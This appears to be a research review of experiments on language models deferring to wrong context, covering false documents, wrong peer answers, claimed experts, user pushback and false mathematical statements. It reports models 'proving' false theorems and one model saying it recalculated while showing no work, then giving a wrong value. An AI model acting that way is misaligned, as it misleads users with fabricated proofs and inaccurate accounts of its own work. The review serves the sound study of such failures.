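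Jeripity Venkata separated the results by whether the model's unaided answer was right, but only for the version with the single-message reminder. Llama adopted the false sentence in 83.0 per cent of cases where its unaided answer was wrong and 56.6 per cent where it was right. He had expected the opposite, that models would be least likely to abandon their wrong answers. For the other four models, whether the unaided answer was right made no reliable difference. GPT-5.5 switched on 98.3 per cent of the questions it had got wrong and 98.2 per cent of those it had got right.

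That second figure is a rate of abandoning correct answers, and it is nearly ten times the 10.1 per cent that Ravikiran and Vohra found for GPT-5.4 when a sentence reported someone's choice on a multiple-choice test. The models and questions differ, and so does the apparent purpose of the sentence, since a plain statement followed by a question about it resembles a reading exercise. When nearly every answer follows the text, any protection that competence gives cannot show up in the results.

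The false answers may also have been easier to reject for some subjects. They were drawn at random from answers of the same type, so one named the Assyrian king Shamshi-Adad I as the father of the American senator Rand Paul, and another credited *Breaking Bad*, first broadcast in 2008, to a director who had died decades earlier. A model that has learned the dates can reject such a claim without being sure of the right answer, and it is more likely to have learned them for famous subjects. When Jeripity Venkata removed all 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the sentence alone, the difference between famous and obscure subjects shrank but did not disappear. His regression does not control for whether the unaided answer was right, what kind of fact was involved or how popular the false answer was.

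Fouilhé and colleagues tested whether 31 open models resist false claims about a country's capital more when the country appears often in training data. They estimated this frequency from how often the country's name appears in web pages, Wikipedia and news. In 17 models, higher frequency was clearly associated with more answers from memory. Larger models also relied on memory more across capitals and five other kinds of fact, though the strength of this relation varied greatly between model families.

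They then asked for the same facts with no false statement in the prompt, a control that Longpre and colleagues lacked. The GPT-2 models and all but the largest Pythia models, another older family, could not name a single book's author. Their failure to resist false claims about authors therefore does not show whether they would defer to a prompt that contradicted what they knew. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85 per cent or more of the capitals and official languages, so false statements about those facts usually contradicted something the models knew.

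The effect of frequency disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on so much text may store even rare countries firmly, or that the study's frequency estimates may not match the training data. A simpler possible explanation is that the two models almost never resisted the document, which left frequency with little to predict. With the standard question format, they gave the remembered capital in only 0.0 and 2.1 per cent of cases. When the question instead ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", and likewise for other countries, these rates rose to about 95 per cent. The models therefore knew the capitals, and the question format determined whether they gave them.

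Even so, all 31 models adopted the false claim more often when given a coherent supporting passage of about 120 tokens (word pieces) than when given a single sentence. The median increase was 19 percentage points. This supports Xie and colleagues' view that fluent evidence makes models more likely to adopt a claim, although the increase ranged from 1 point to 57.

### What the task requires

In his third situation, Jeripity Venkata tested how much an instruction could reduce the models' default deference to the document. On 100 questions, he told them to use their own knowledge and warned them that the document might contain errors. Gemini adopted 11.8 per cent of the false sentences, down from 96 per cent when it had given its own answer first. GPT-5.5 and Claude fell to 6.1 and 7.6 per cent. Llama and DeepSeek followed the instruction much less, still adopting 50.6 and 70.8 per cent. A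 subject's fame still helped. Claude adopted the false sentence for 4 of the 34 obscure subjects and none of the 33 famous ones.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze varied the task more widely while keeping the facts the same. Some tasks required only copying a sentence from the passage. Others required an answer based only on the passage, an answer based only on memory, or both answers. The passage agreed with the model's answer from memory, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. If a model answered that boulders had carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible passage might attribute the grooves to Mars's gravity, and an absurd one to a dance party.

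Conflict between the passage and the model's memory hardly affected copying, but it reduced performance whenever the model had to use knowledge. On questions to be answered from memory, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 per cent with a passage that agreed with its memory, 71.8 with an absurd contradiction and only 33.7 with a plausible one. When it had to answer from the passage alone, it was about 31 points less accurate with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with its memory, so memory also interfered with answers that should have come only from the passage.

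The score of 33.7 looks far worse than GPT-5.5's 6.1 per cent adoption under a similar instruction, but *Task Matters* used longer passages than Jeripity Venkata's single sentences, and more disputable facts. Its questions have two or more acceptable answers, and it treats whichever one the model consistently favours as the model's belief. A model that abandons such a belief for a plausible alternative has disobeyed the instruction, but it has not necessarily given up a true answer. Consistently favouring an answer was evidently weak protection against a passage that contradicted it.

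Memory can also distort the scoring of these experiments when another model does the marking. GPT-4o was judging whether answers matched a passage that recommended sandpaper and motor oil for toothache, and it marked a faithful answer as incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On a sample of 50 answers, Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and a human marker and 0.90 between two humans. Sun, Bai and Dredze switched to multiple-choice questions for this reason.

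### Facts that change and facts that don't

A sensible reader would also consider whether a fact can change. A baseball player may have moved to a new team since a model's training ended, but his birthplace won't have changed. For *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) collected 2,380 facts that changed in 2025 and a similar number of stable ones, then wrote short true and false paragraphs about them with the help of a language model. They told the models they tested to evaluate the context critically and decide whether to answer from it or from memory.

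Six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, adopted the false answer in 58 to 94 per cent of cases when given a false paragraph about a stable fact. When given a true paragraph about a fact that had changed, they gave the new, correct answer in 52 to 83 per cent of cases. Five of the six followed the false paragraphs more often than the true ones, whereas a reader who considered how likely each fact was to change would do the opposite. The comparison is rough because the false paragraphs were written to support an answer, while the true ones were condensed from Wikipedia pages and may have stated theirs less directly.

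The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 57.0 per cent of the stable questions correctly with no paragraph and 33.6 per cent with a false one. Qwen-3-8B fell from 42.8 to 11.4 per cent. Wallat and colleagues also found that knowing the original answer had little effect on how readily a model accepted the paragraph. Popularity is not a factor in this comparison or in the one between right and wrong answers in Jeripity Venkata's single-message test, which also showed only slight protection from knowledge.

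Asking the models to consider whether the answer might have changed did not make them more selective. GPT-OSS-120B's correct answers from true paragraphs rose from 63.7 to 74.5 per cent, but it adopted false claims about stable facts almost as often as before (57.5 per cent, down from 57.8). The smaller GPT-OSS-20B accepted more true claims and more false ones.

### Confidence without a way to check

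In several of these experiments, models resist wrong context more when they are more confident. The effect appears when confidence is measured by token probability in ClashEval, by fame in Jeripity Venkata's longer conversations, and by word frequency in about half of Fouilhé and colleagues' models. But it often disappears when a prompt invites the model to answer from the text, and it can reappear when the wording changes. A model's resistance on one set of recall questions therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will handle the same facts in another prompt.

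Confidence is also of limited use on a recall question. The model can check a claim against other things it remembers, and so reject a dead director or a daily dose of 300 mg. This catches absurd errors but misses plausible ones, which a real document is more likely to contain. The model also cannot confirm its answer by recalling it again. GPT-4o could have repeatedly recalled 20 mg as the maximum dose of olanzapine without getting closer to 30 mg.

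## Answers that can be worked out and facts that can only be recalled

If competence protects models from wrong text, the protection should be easiest to see on questions whose answers can be worked out, because a model can check those answers without relying on memory.

"Competence protects" could mean that models defer less often to wrong context on questions they can answer, or, much more strongly, that they hardly ever abandon an answer they can reliably reach. Experiments support the weaker claim and contradict the stronger one. A separate claim is that ignorance causes deference, because a model with no answer of its own has nothing to compare with the text. Experimental results conflict on that claim.

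### One wrong peer, or four

Hussain and Nielbo asked 23 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) each question twice, first alone and then with a fabricated list of answers attributed to other AI assistants. The models have 14 to 70 billion parameters and date from 2023 to 2026, so the study leaves out the large commercial systems. The questions came from two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and GPQA, and from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models answer in their own words. For the multiple-choice tests, a fixed rule picked the wrong option regardless of how plausible it was. For SimpleQA, GPT-4o mini wrote a plausible wrong answer. All but one of the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

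The table gives the percentage of correct unaided answers that models replaced with the wrong answer in the list.

| What the peers claimed | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, wrong | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Three wrong, one right | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| Four wrong, stated plainly | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| Four wrong, "absolutely certain" | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| Four wrong, with a short reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

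The models abandoned more correct answers with each additional voice supporting a wrong one, but the group was less persuasive when it expressed certainty. The "short reason" was an empty remark that the answer fits the standard interpretation, so its small effect is poor evidence about real arguments. Hussain and Nielbo had no control with harmless filler text, but when models abandoned an answer under the plain unanimous claim, they switched to the exact answer the group had named in between 84 and 89 per cent of cases, whereas general confusion would have scattered their choices.

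How much a model should defer to its peers depends on how reliable and how independent they are, and the prompt gives no information about either. Under the Bayesian rule for four options, a source that is right half the time multiplies the odds of the answer it names by 3. Four such sources multiply them by 81 if they are independent. A model that is 95 per cent sure of its own answer, with its remaining doubt spread evenly, gives the named answer odds of 1 to 59. Four independent peers would raise these to 81 to 59, and the model should switch. If all four had copied one source, the odds would be only 3 to 59, and the model should keep its own answer. Some deference to a unanimous group is therefore reasonable. A single wrong peer is a cleaner test, and it still overturned about one in nine correct MMLU answers.

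### Accuracy, size and guessing

On MMLU, Yi-1.5-34B gave up only 1.8 per cent of its correct answers in deference to the unanimous group, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite gave up 83.7 per cent. More accurate models tended to give up fewer, with a correlation of −0.64 on MMLU and −0.49 on GPQA, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. Model size, measured by the number of parameters used for each word, was not significantly correlated with deference on any of the three tests, and the correlation on MMLU was only +0.01. Fouilhé and colleagues had found that larger models relied more on memory for questions about capitals and similar facts, so the effect of size evidently depends on the models or the task.

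Deference is much more strongly correlated with accuracy across subjects than across models. When Hussain and Nielbo averaged all 23 models within each of MMLU's 57 subjects, the correlation was −0.92, with less deference in subjects where accuracy was higher. Averaging over so many models removes noise, which strengthens any correlation, and lucky guesses strengthen this one too.

To filter out guesses, Hussain and Nielbo kept only the correct answers that had survived one wrong peer. Four wrong peers overturned 14.7 per cent of these on MMLU, against 73.4 per cent of the rest. On GPQA the figures were 34.4 and 84.0 per cent. The size of this gap doesn't measure guessing, since four wrong peers will usually overturn an answer that one can overturn, whatever the reason. A more useful result is that, among the kept answers, more accurate models tended to have a smaller share overturned, with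 a correlation of −0.62 on MMLU and −0.40 on GPQA. Hussain and Nielbo don't report whether the much stronger relation across subjects also holds among the kept answers.

On SimpleQA, where models can only recall the answer, accuracy and deference were barely related (−0.17). Hussain and Nielbo consider this natural, because knowing many facts does not help a model check any one of them. SimpleQA is a weak test of this point because the models answered only 9.4 per cent of the questions correctly on average, and most had similar scores. Still, Yi-1.5-34B, the firmest model on both multiple-choice tests, gave up 63.0 per cent of its correct SimpleQA answers. Models gave up 77.5 per cent of correct answers that were numbers, 74.4 per cent of dates and 59.8 per cent of people's names. A bare number probably gives a model less to compare with its other memories than a name does.

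Hussain and Nielbo sorted MMLU's subjects into 20 that are mostly derivable, such as physics and formal logic, and 37 that are mostly recall, such as history and law. Models that answered at once resisted wrong context less in the derivable subjects, keeping 70.7 per cent of their correct answers, compared with 76.3 per cent in the recall subjects. The derivable subjects were harder for them, which may account for the difference. In any case, being able to work out an answer doesn't protect a model that answers without doing so. When the models reasoned first, resistance rose by 7.2 points in the derivable subjects and by an insignificant 0.9 in the recall subjects.

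The more accurate models may resist wrong peers partly because they are less likely to change their answers at all. When all four peers gave the right answer on MMLU, the more accurate models tended to correct fewer of their mistakes (accuracy and receptivity correlated at −0.42). The comparison is not quite fair, because their mistakes are probably on harder questions. Still, being better at judging claims should help a model resist wrong peers without making it less likely to accept right ones.

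### Proofs of false theorems

Hussain and Nielbo tested wrong answers only on questions that a model had answered correctly, so their study cannot show whether a model defers more to wrong claims on questions it can't answer. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *BrokenMath*, cover both cases. They collected more than 600 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had GPT-5 mini turn them into plausible but false statements, using the official or a verified solution as a guide. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist revised the statements and discarded those that were meaningless or too obviously false, which left 501. For example, a problem that asked for a proof that a certain polynomial has a non-real root was changed to ask for a proof that it has none.

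Eleven models were then asked to prove the false statements. GPT-5 mini classified the replies by majority vote over five runs and agreed with human labels on 95 per cent of a sample of 240. GPT-5 "proved" the false statement 28.5 per cent of the time, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70.1 per cent of the time. Models that solved more of the original problems generally produced fewer false proofs, with a correlation of −0.68. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's false-proof rate was 37.1 per cent, about half of DeepSeek-V3.1's, although the two models solved almost the same share of the original problems (48.5 and 48.7 per cent).

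Petrov and colleagues split each model's results on the 318 proof problems by whether the model had solved the original problem. The table gives the percentage of false statements that each model claimed to prove.

| Model | Original solved | Original not solved | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.6 | 83.3 | 27.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.8 | 47.2 | 26.4 |
| o4-mini | 37.1 | 62.1 | 25.0 |
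| Qwen3-4B | 43.8 | 67.0 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2 | 54.8 | 22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.3 | 55.9 | 22.6 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 47.1 | 61.3 | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 57.3 | 70.5 | 13.2 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 34.0 | 46.3 | 12.3 |
| Grok-4 | 41.0 | 44.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.1 | 43.4 | 2.3 |

Every model produced more false proofs where it had failed to solve the original problem. The difference is clearly larger than chance for eight of the eleven models, based on the published margins of error. Solving the original made almost no difference for GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4, but the margins on those two gaps are about 12 and 14 points, so there could still be a moderate effect. A small model graded the proofs of the original problems and sometimes made mistakes. Random errors would put some problems in the wrong group and make the gaps look smaller than they are.

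The table is good evidence that competence and deference are correlated on derivable questions, but not that one causes the other. The problems a model can solve are usually easier, and their false versions may also be easier to detect. Comparing strong and weak models on the same false statement would help separate the effect of competence from that of problem difficulty.

The "solved" column is harder to reconcile with the idea that competence prevents deference. In many of these problems, a correct solution to the original nearly refutes the altered version. A model that can prove that the polynomial has a nonreal root has enough information to reject the claim that it has none. Yet GPT-5 gave supposed proofs of one in five of the false statements whose originals it had solved, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for more than half. Each model's ability was judged from a single solution per problem,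 but a model is unlikely to produce a correct proof by guessing.

A model's accuracy on a set of problems is not enough to predict how often it will accept a false premise about them, because the form of the task also matters. Petrov and colleagues selected proof problems for each model so that its accuracy on them matched its accuracy on problems with a single final answer, about 80 per cent. Most models still produced false proofs more often on the proof problems, by as much as 22.5 points for Qwen3-235B, but DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 18.3 points lower there.

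### Whether the models knew better

A model might try to prove a false statement because it believes the statement or because the user asked. To find out which, Petrov and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to prove the true negation of each false statement. It tried to in 97.7 per cent of cases, and they traced the rest to misunderstandings of the problem. They conclude that the model argues for whichever side it is told to prove.

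That seems right, and it rules out that the model firmly believed the false statements, but it doesn't show that the model knew they were false. A student with no idea which of two opposite statements is true would also try to prove whichever one was on the exam. Petrov and colleagues counted attempted disproofs rather than valid ones, and they tested one of their weaker models, which solved only a third of the original problems. Asking the model neutrally whether each statement was true would have revealed more. Kawada and Kellis did something close to that with their logic problems, where models deferred even though they knew the right answer.

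Noticing a flaw may also be a separate skill from solving problems. SOOHAK, a benchmark by 64 mathematicians, includes 99 problems that have no valid answer because they contain a contradiction or lack an assumption. No model identified the flaw in as many as half of them, according to The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems*. GLM-5 did best, ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which led on the research-level problems. Larger models and models that reasoned longer solved more problems but didn't get comparably better at spotting flaws. These problems differ from a false theorem, which a model can refute, but the results suggest that models don't necessarily become more cautious about what the user has written as they get better at ordinary mathematics.

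### Answers a model is certain of

Instead of relying on a single solution, Huang and Zhang asked eleven commercial models the same question 21 times before anyone objected to the answer. Their main questions are 240 short moral stories, each of which the model must call wrong or acceptable. From the share p of answers on one side, they calculate how close the model is to its own boundary between the two verdicts:

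u = 1 − |2p − 1|

The value of u is 0 if all 21 answers agree and close to 1 if they split almost evenly. The effects below are net of the changes that happened without an objection.

Objections changed far more answers near the boundary, on stories where at least 4 of the 21 answers were in the minority, than on stories where all 21 agreed. The difference was about 40 points for "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong" (or its opposite, where the model had said "wrong") and about 37 points for the milder "I don't think your answer is right". These figures are averages over ten of the models, excluding GPT-6 Astra.

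Models still gave up answers they had been certain of. Claude Sonnet 5 said 21 times out of 21 that it was acceptable for a man to pour water on an open wound to clean it. After the user disagreed fairly confidently, it called this wrong. Across all the stories where its 21 answers had agreed, the same line changed 17.5 per cent more answers than the control did. The average effect over the whole set was 25.5 points, and the stories it was certain about contributed about 15 of those. The ten stories nearest its boundary contributed only about 4, because there were so few of them, although the effect on them was 91.7 points. In the three models that the opinion moved most, the stories the model was certain about account for between 53 and 61 per cent of the total effect.

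An operator who worried only about uncertain questions would therefore miss more than half of the changed answers in these models. But certainty about a moral story doesn't show competence, because the stories have no agreed right answer in this experiment. A model may also reasonably give some weight to another person's moral view. The results vary by model, and GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict in 2 of 24,000 replays of its first answers.

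### When a model redoes the calculation

Huang and Zhang ran the same objections on arithmetic, where each answer is right or wrong. The model has to work out whether one of two counters ends above or below a given number after a small program updates them by fixed rules. Each of the six models was certain of between zero and four questions, too few to repeat the comparison between certain and uncertain answers. The replies still show what each model did when a user disagreed.

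Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually recalculated when a user objected, even if the objection was mistaken. With no objection, 15 per cent of its replies contained visible calculation. Four of the six polite objections raised this to between 70 and 91 per cent, and when it recalculated, it finished on the correct side 85 to 94 per cent of the time. The fairly confident opinion made it drop wrong answers much more often than right ones, by 51 points after adjustment for which answer it normally gave.

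Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same opportunity but seldom used it. When the user gave the fairly confident opinion, 98 per cent of Haiku's replies without visible work switched sides, and it dropped right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. In one conversation, the true value after 54 rounds was 87. Haiku had correctly answered that the value was below 93.5, but its working had ended at 93, so it did not quite know the answer. When the user disagreed, Haiku said it was recalculating carefully, showed no work, and gave a value of 94. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", Haiku instead dropped wrong answers more often than right ones, by 17.5 points.

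Resistance on one kind of question did not carry over to the other. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash were among the models that an opinion moved most on moral stories, but they barely moved on arithmetic. Haiku moved by 68 to 75 points almost everywhere on arithmetic, but by only 13 on the moral stories. Being able to check an answer therefore protects a model only if it does check, which depends on its habits as much as its ability.

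Earlier working can also protect an answer. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's first answer with text they had generated. When this text contained the full correct calculation, objections raised the rate at which the model gave up the right answer by only 4 to 6 percentage points. When it gave only the final value and the verdict, the increase was 17 to 32 points. A calculation with one planted error protected the wrong answer as well. Sonnet corrected it in 57 per cent of replies to the mild dispute, much less often than when it saw only the wrong value. On six new programs, the results were too uncertain to confirm that correct working protects an answer. Written working seems to make the model less likely to change any answer, so it helps accuracy only to the extent that the working is right.

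### Firm answers that are wrong

In *AssertBench*, Lee and Chowdhary (2025) found that most of the models they tested deferred less on statements they had misjudged, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance caused deference. They took 2,000 true statements from a fact-checking dataset and presented each one from a user who doesn't know whether it is true, a user who claims to know it is true, and a user who claims to know it is false. A model holds firm if it gives both confident users the same verdict. Six of seven models, all but Claude 3.5 Haiku, held firm more often on statements they had misjudged for the neutral user than on statements they had judged correctly.

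This is a real problem for the idea that models rely on others when they lack knowledge, but the comparison is uneven because all the statements are true. When a model had judged a statement correctly, the misleading user called the statement incorrect. When a model had misjudged it, the user who disagreed with the model was right, so a model that held firm was often rejecting a correction. Lee and Chowdhary's result therefore partly reflects low receptivity, and it doesn't show how the models would treat a wrong claim about something they didn't know. A model could also count as firm without repeating its neutral verdict. If it called a statement false for the neutral user and true for both confident users, it would count as firm on a fact it "doesn't know".

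The evidence is also uneven across the seven models, all of which are now old. Lee and Chowdhary used a one-sided test for each model, in the direction they report. With two-sided tests, o3-mini's result would fall just short of significance at the usual threshold, though the others would still pass.

Stated confidence was a better predictor than correctness of whether a model would keep its answer. In six of the seven models, average confidence was higher for statements on which it did. For o3-mini, it was about 89 per cent for those statements and 71 per cent for those on which it switched. A confidently wrong model would keep its answer for the same reason as a confidently correct one. This fits Jeripity Venkata's finding that GPT-5.5 switched equally often whether its unaided answer had been right or wrong. It also suggests that a model that doesn't know the right answer may be easy to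 sway if it has no idea, but not if it has a settled misconception.

### Wrong hints on hard questions

In *SemVerBench*, Chen and Liu (2026) tested wrong hints on questions that models often get wrong but could in principle work out. Software projects declare which versions of a library they accept, and fixed rules determine whether a given version qualifies. In Cargo, the package manager for the Rust language, version 1.0.5 does not satisfy ">1", which means 2.0.0 or later. The tested models often answer that it does.

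Chen and Liu added a mild hint of the form "I think the answer is ..." to 61 of the questions on which models had done worst. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No hint | Uninformative hint | Right hint | Wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 75 | 93 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67 | 72 | 97 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57 | 57 | 66 | 62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51 | 56 | 57 | 57 |
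| GPT-4o | 44 | 54 | 52 | 56 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39 | 49 | 56 | 57 |

No model scored lower with a wrong hint than with no hint. Scores might have risen anyway, because the questions were chosen for poor results, and scores on such questions tend to improve on another attempt. The uninformative hint is a better comparison, and every model scored at least slightly higher with a wrong hint than with an uninformative one. The differences are small, given that one question is worth 1.6 points, and Chen and Liu ran each condition only once.

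These questions have only two possible answers, so a wrong hint contradicts the model on questions it would have got right and matches its answer on the rest. GPT-5.1 gained 18 points with wrong hints, or about 11 questions, and all of that gain must have come from questions where the hint matched its original error. Chen and Liu suggest that any hint, right or wrong, may prompt a model to reconsider the question, which would explain the gain.

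Chen and Liu also conclude that models readily adopt correct hints. That is true of the two Claude models, but the three OpenAI models scored about the same with right and wrong hints. The OpenAI models were the least competent on these questions, and their answers depended least on the hint's content. So not knowing the answer isn't enough to make a model defer. This result applies to mild suggestions, since a forceful hint or a unanimous group might have influenced them more.

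The same benchmark could be used to test directly whether competence makes models resist wrong hints. When Chen and Liu put the relevant rule in the prompt, accuracy across all 240 questions rose from 80.4 to 91 per cent for GPT-5.1 and from 90.6 to 100 per cent for Opus. They did not combine the rule with wrong hints. If models resisted those hints more when given the rule, that would be much stronger evidence of a causal effect than any correlation across subjects or problems.

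### Failing to prove a claim without accepting it

A model that cannot settle a question can also admit it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a benchmark that tests for this by asking models to try to prove false statements from research mathematics. It is run by MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics. The early editions altered true results from the abstracts of recent papers. Since August 2026, each statement has been an earlier claim that a new paper refutes, such as a disproved conjecture. One concerns a type of finite group in which two randomly chosen elements would have a probability of exactly 1/17 of commuting, meaning that the order in which they are multiplied doesn't matter. Models can run calculations but have no internet access, so they cannot look up the paper. A judge model separates replies that claim a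 proof from those that reject the statement, change it or admit failure.

In the August edition, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement, though the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, sometimes did. On a companion benchmark of research questions with definite answers, GPT-6.1 Sol presented all its wrong answers as guesses. GPT-5's rate of false proofs on BrokenMath was much higher, at 28.5 per cent, but BrokenMath differs from the August edition in difficulty, available tools and wording. Models can report failure more easily when asked to "try to prove" something than when told to prove it.

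Dekoninck and colleagues count an admission of failure as an honest reply, so GPT-6.1 Sol's clean record does not mean that it refuted every statement. Its behaviour on the companion benchmark is better evidence of how it handles ignorance. Its answers to questions beyond its competence were wrong, but it marked them as guesses. A model that does the same with a false premise can avoid endorsing it even when it cannot refute it. In the BrokenMath results, the models that failed to solve a problem and then "proved" its false version had also failed to report that they lacked the solution.

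## How confidence, claimed authority and placement change the effect

A model may keep a correct answer when one source contradicts it but drop it when another does, even if neither gives a reason. In an example from Ravikiran and Vohra, GPT-5.4 had to translate "Leo is taller than Cathy" into logical notation, where Txy means that x is taller than y. It correctly chose Tlc and kept this answer when told in the prompt that another AI assistant had chosen Tcl. When told that a subject expert had chosen Tcl, it switched, although it could have checked the notation in both cases.

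### The rank of the source

Ravikiran and Vohra tested such sentences on 5,000 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 each in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. They gave four models eleven versions of each question, which produced 220,000 answers. The misleading versions of a question all named the same wrong option and differed only in the sentence that introduced it. The sentence about an expert changed 41.1 per cent of the answers that had been right without a claim, while a sentence saying that most people chose the option changed 12.5 per cent. The table gives this percentage for each model.

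| Who chose the wrong option | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subject expert | 37.0 | 66.0 | 17.0 | 37.0 |
| Most people | 12.9 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 20.4 |
| A student (who "guessed") | 5.4 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 34.7 |
| Another AI assistant | 1.3 | 11.1 | 7.0 | 18.1 |
| A source correct 90% of the time | 20.3 | 58.6 | 9.6 | 25.9 |
| A source correct 50% of the time | 2.1 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 28.2 |
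| A source correct 20% of the time | 2.6 | 1.3 | 7.4 | 27.3 |

The models had to reply with a single letter, and Ravikiran and Vohra switched off extended reasoning where they could, so these rates describe models that answer immediately. The pooled figures overstate the effect in English for some models. Averaged over the four claimed sources (expert, majority, student and AI assistant), Claude abandoned 3.8 per cent of its right answers in English and 24.0 per cent in Tamil. The Indian-language questions were different and harder, so the gap may have little to do with language.

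The three rows with a stated accuracy show whether models use information about how reliable a source is. By the Bayesian rule, a source that is right with probability r multiplies the odds of the answer it names, on a question with k options, by

(k − 1) · r / (1 − r)

For the many questions with ten options, the factor is 2.25 for a source that is right 20 per cent of the time, 9 for one that is right half the time, and 81 for one that is right 90 per cent of the time. A sensible reader would therefore switch far more often for the most accurate source than for the least accurate. Gemma did, while Claude reacted only to the 90 per cent source. Qwen switched about equally often for all three. GPT-5.4 seldom switched, but it treated the three sources almost alike, so its low switching rate does not show good judgement.

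All four models followed the unnamed expert more often than the source with a stated accuracy of 90 per cent, although the margins of error overlap for every model except Claude. The prompt contained no evidence that experts were right more than nine times in ten on these questions, which would have justified the preference. The word "expert" also made models more likely to accept right answers. When the expert named the correct option, the models chose it in 84.9 per cent of valid replies, compared with 73.8 per cent when the majority named it. Their accuracy without any claim was 49.2 per cent.

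*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) divided expertise into four ranks and tested eleven open models on mathematics, law and medicine. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, a small DeepSeek-R1 model answered 54.3 per cent correctly unaided. A first-year medical student's endorsement of a wrong option lowered its accuracy by 1.9 points, and a board-certified physician's lowered it by 35.6. The physician's wrong endorsement also made the model more confident in its answers. Oddly, the student's endorsement lowered accuracy more when the option was right (12.7 points) than when it was wrong.

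Mammen and colleagues' method cannot support their conclusion that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others, because they read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters before the model had written any reasoning. One of their reasoning models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, scored 25.7 per cent on MedQA this way, about what random guessing among four options would score.

A source's authority also matters when the user doesn't ask whether a claim is true. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, with requests for study resources or academic papers about a false statement. In all five languages tested, the models objected less often when the user attributed the statement to a textbook rather than a friend.

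### A source against the user

Much work on deference concerns sycophancy, in which a model defers to the user. Kumar and Chopra compared the effect of wrong claims from a user with that of wrong claims from a source. They had eight models answer trivia questions in their own words. One version of the prompt included "According to the verified source, the answer is ...". In the other, the user claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer.

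Wrong claims from the source raised Grok-4.20's share of wrong answers by 79.6 points, while those from the user raised it by 0.8. In GPT-5.4, the source's claims added 34.5 points, and the user's slightly reduced wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-26B also followed the source far more than the user. The difference was small in Qwen3.5-27B, and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed neither. An operator who tested Grok only with users' claims would have concluded that wrong suggestions had almost no effect on it.

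These two sentences differ in more than the speaker, because "pretty sure" admits some doubt and "verified" implies that someone has checked. Kumar and Chopra therefore used another version that quotes the same claim in both cases and says beforehand whether the speaker is a verified expert source or the user. The gap was still 20 points in Qwen3.5, 34 in OLMo-3.1 and 50 in GPT-OSS. Because only the source is described as an expert, the gap reflects claimed expertise as well as whether the speaker is the user.

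Kumar and Chopra then looked for the difference inside the models. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers as it processes text. They averaged these numbers over prompts with the source's wrong claim, subtracted the average for prompts with no claim, and called the result the source direction. They computed a user direction in the same way. Removing a direction from the model's internal state as it answers shows how much the model's deference depends on that direction.

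In Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction cut agreement with the wrong source by 64 to 78 points, whereas removing the user direction cut it by 11 points at most. Reducing a model's deference to users may therefore leave its deference to sources largely unchanged. The effects on agreement with the user were less separate. In OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction cut agreement with the user by 37 points, and removing the user direction cut it by 34.

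### Doubt, plain statement and emphasis

Most comparisons of sources change the wording along with the speaker. In October 2026, Ni varied the two separately by adding a short note to the prompt of one model, Qwen3.5-27B. The note came from the session organiser, a named professor or another participant. It either stated "The answer is B" or said that the answer was probably B but the writer was not sure. Some notes also gave a false rationale, which Claude Opus 5.5 had written to be as persuasive as possible. The model wrote two to four sentences of reasoning before it answered.

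The table gives the error rate on Ni's known items, which was 0.9 per cent with no note.

| Note from | Bare note, before the question | Bare note, after the options | False rationale, before the question | False rationale, after the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant, hedged | 6.1 | 6.6 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Participant, assertive | 12.5 | 17.8 | 66.1 | 26.8 |
| Organiser, hedged | 9.3 | 12.2 | 64.5 | 32.0 |
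| Organiser, assertive | 29.3 | 49.9 | 90.0 | 81.9 |

The model was almost perfectly reliable on these questions, yet one sentence from a confident organiser made it wrong half the time. Few sources are reliable enough to justify that. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 99 per cent and puts the rest on the option named in the note. By the rule for four options, the organiser would have to be correct about 97 per cent of the time before the model should switch. Someone who runs a quiz may well hold the answer key, so whether the model should defer to the organiser is debatable. But the professor, who presumably doesn't have the key, had nearly the same effect, with a difference of less than two points averaged over all conditions.

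Claimed authority and an assertive tone also reinforce each other. When a bare note comes after the options, attributing it to an organiser rather than a participant adds about 6 points if the note is hedged and 32 if it is assertive.

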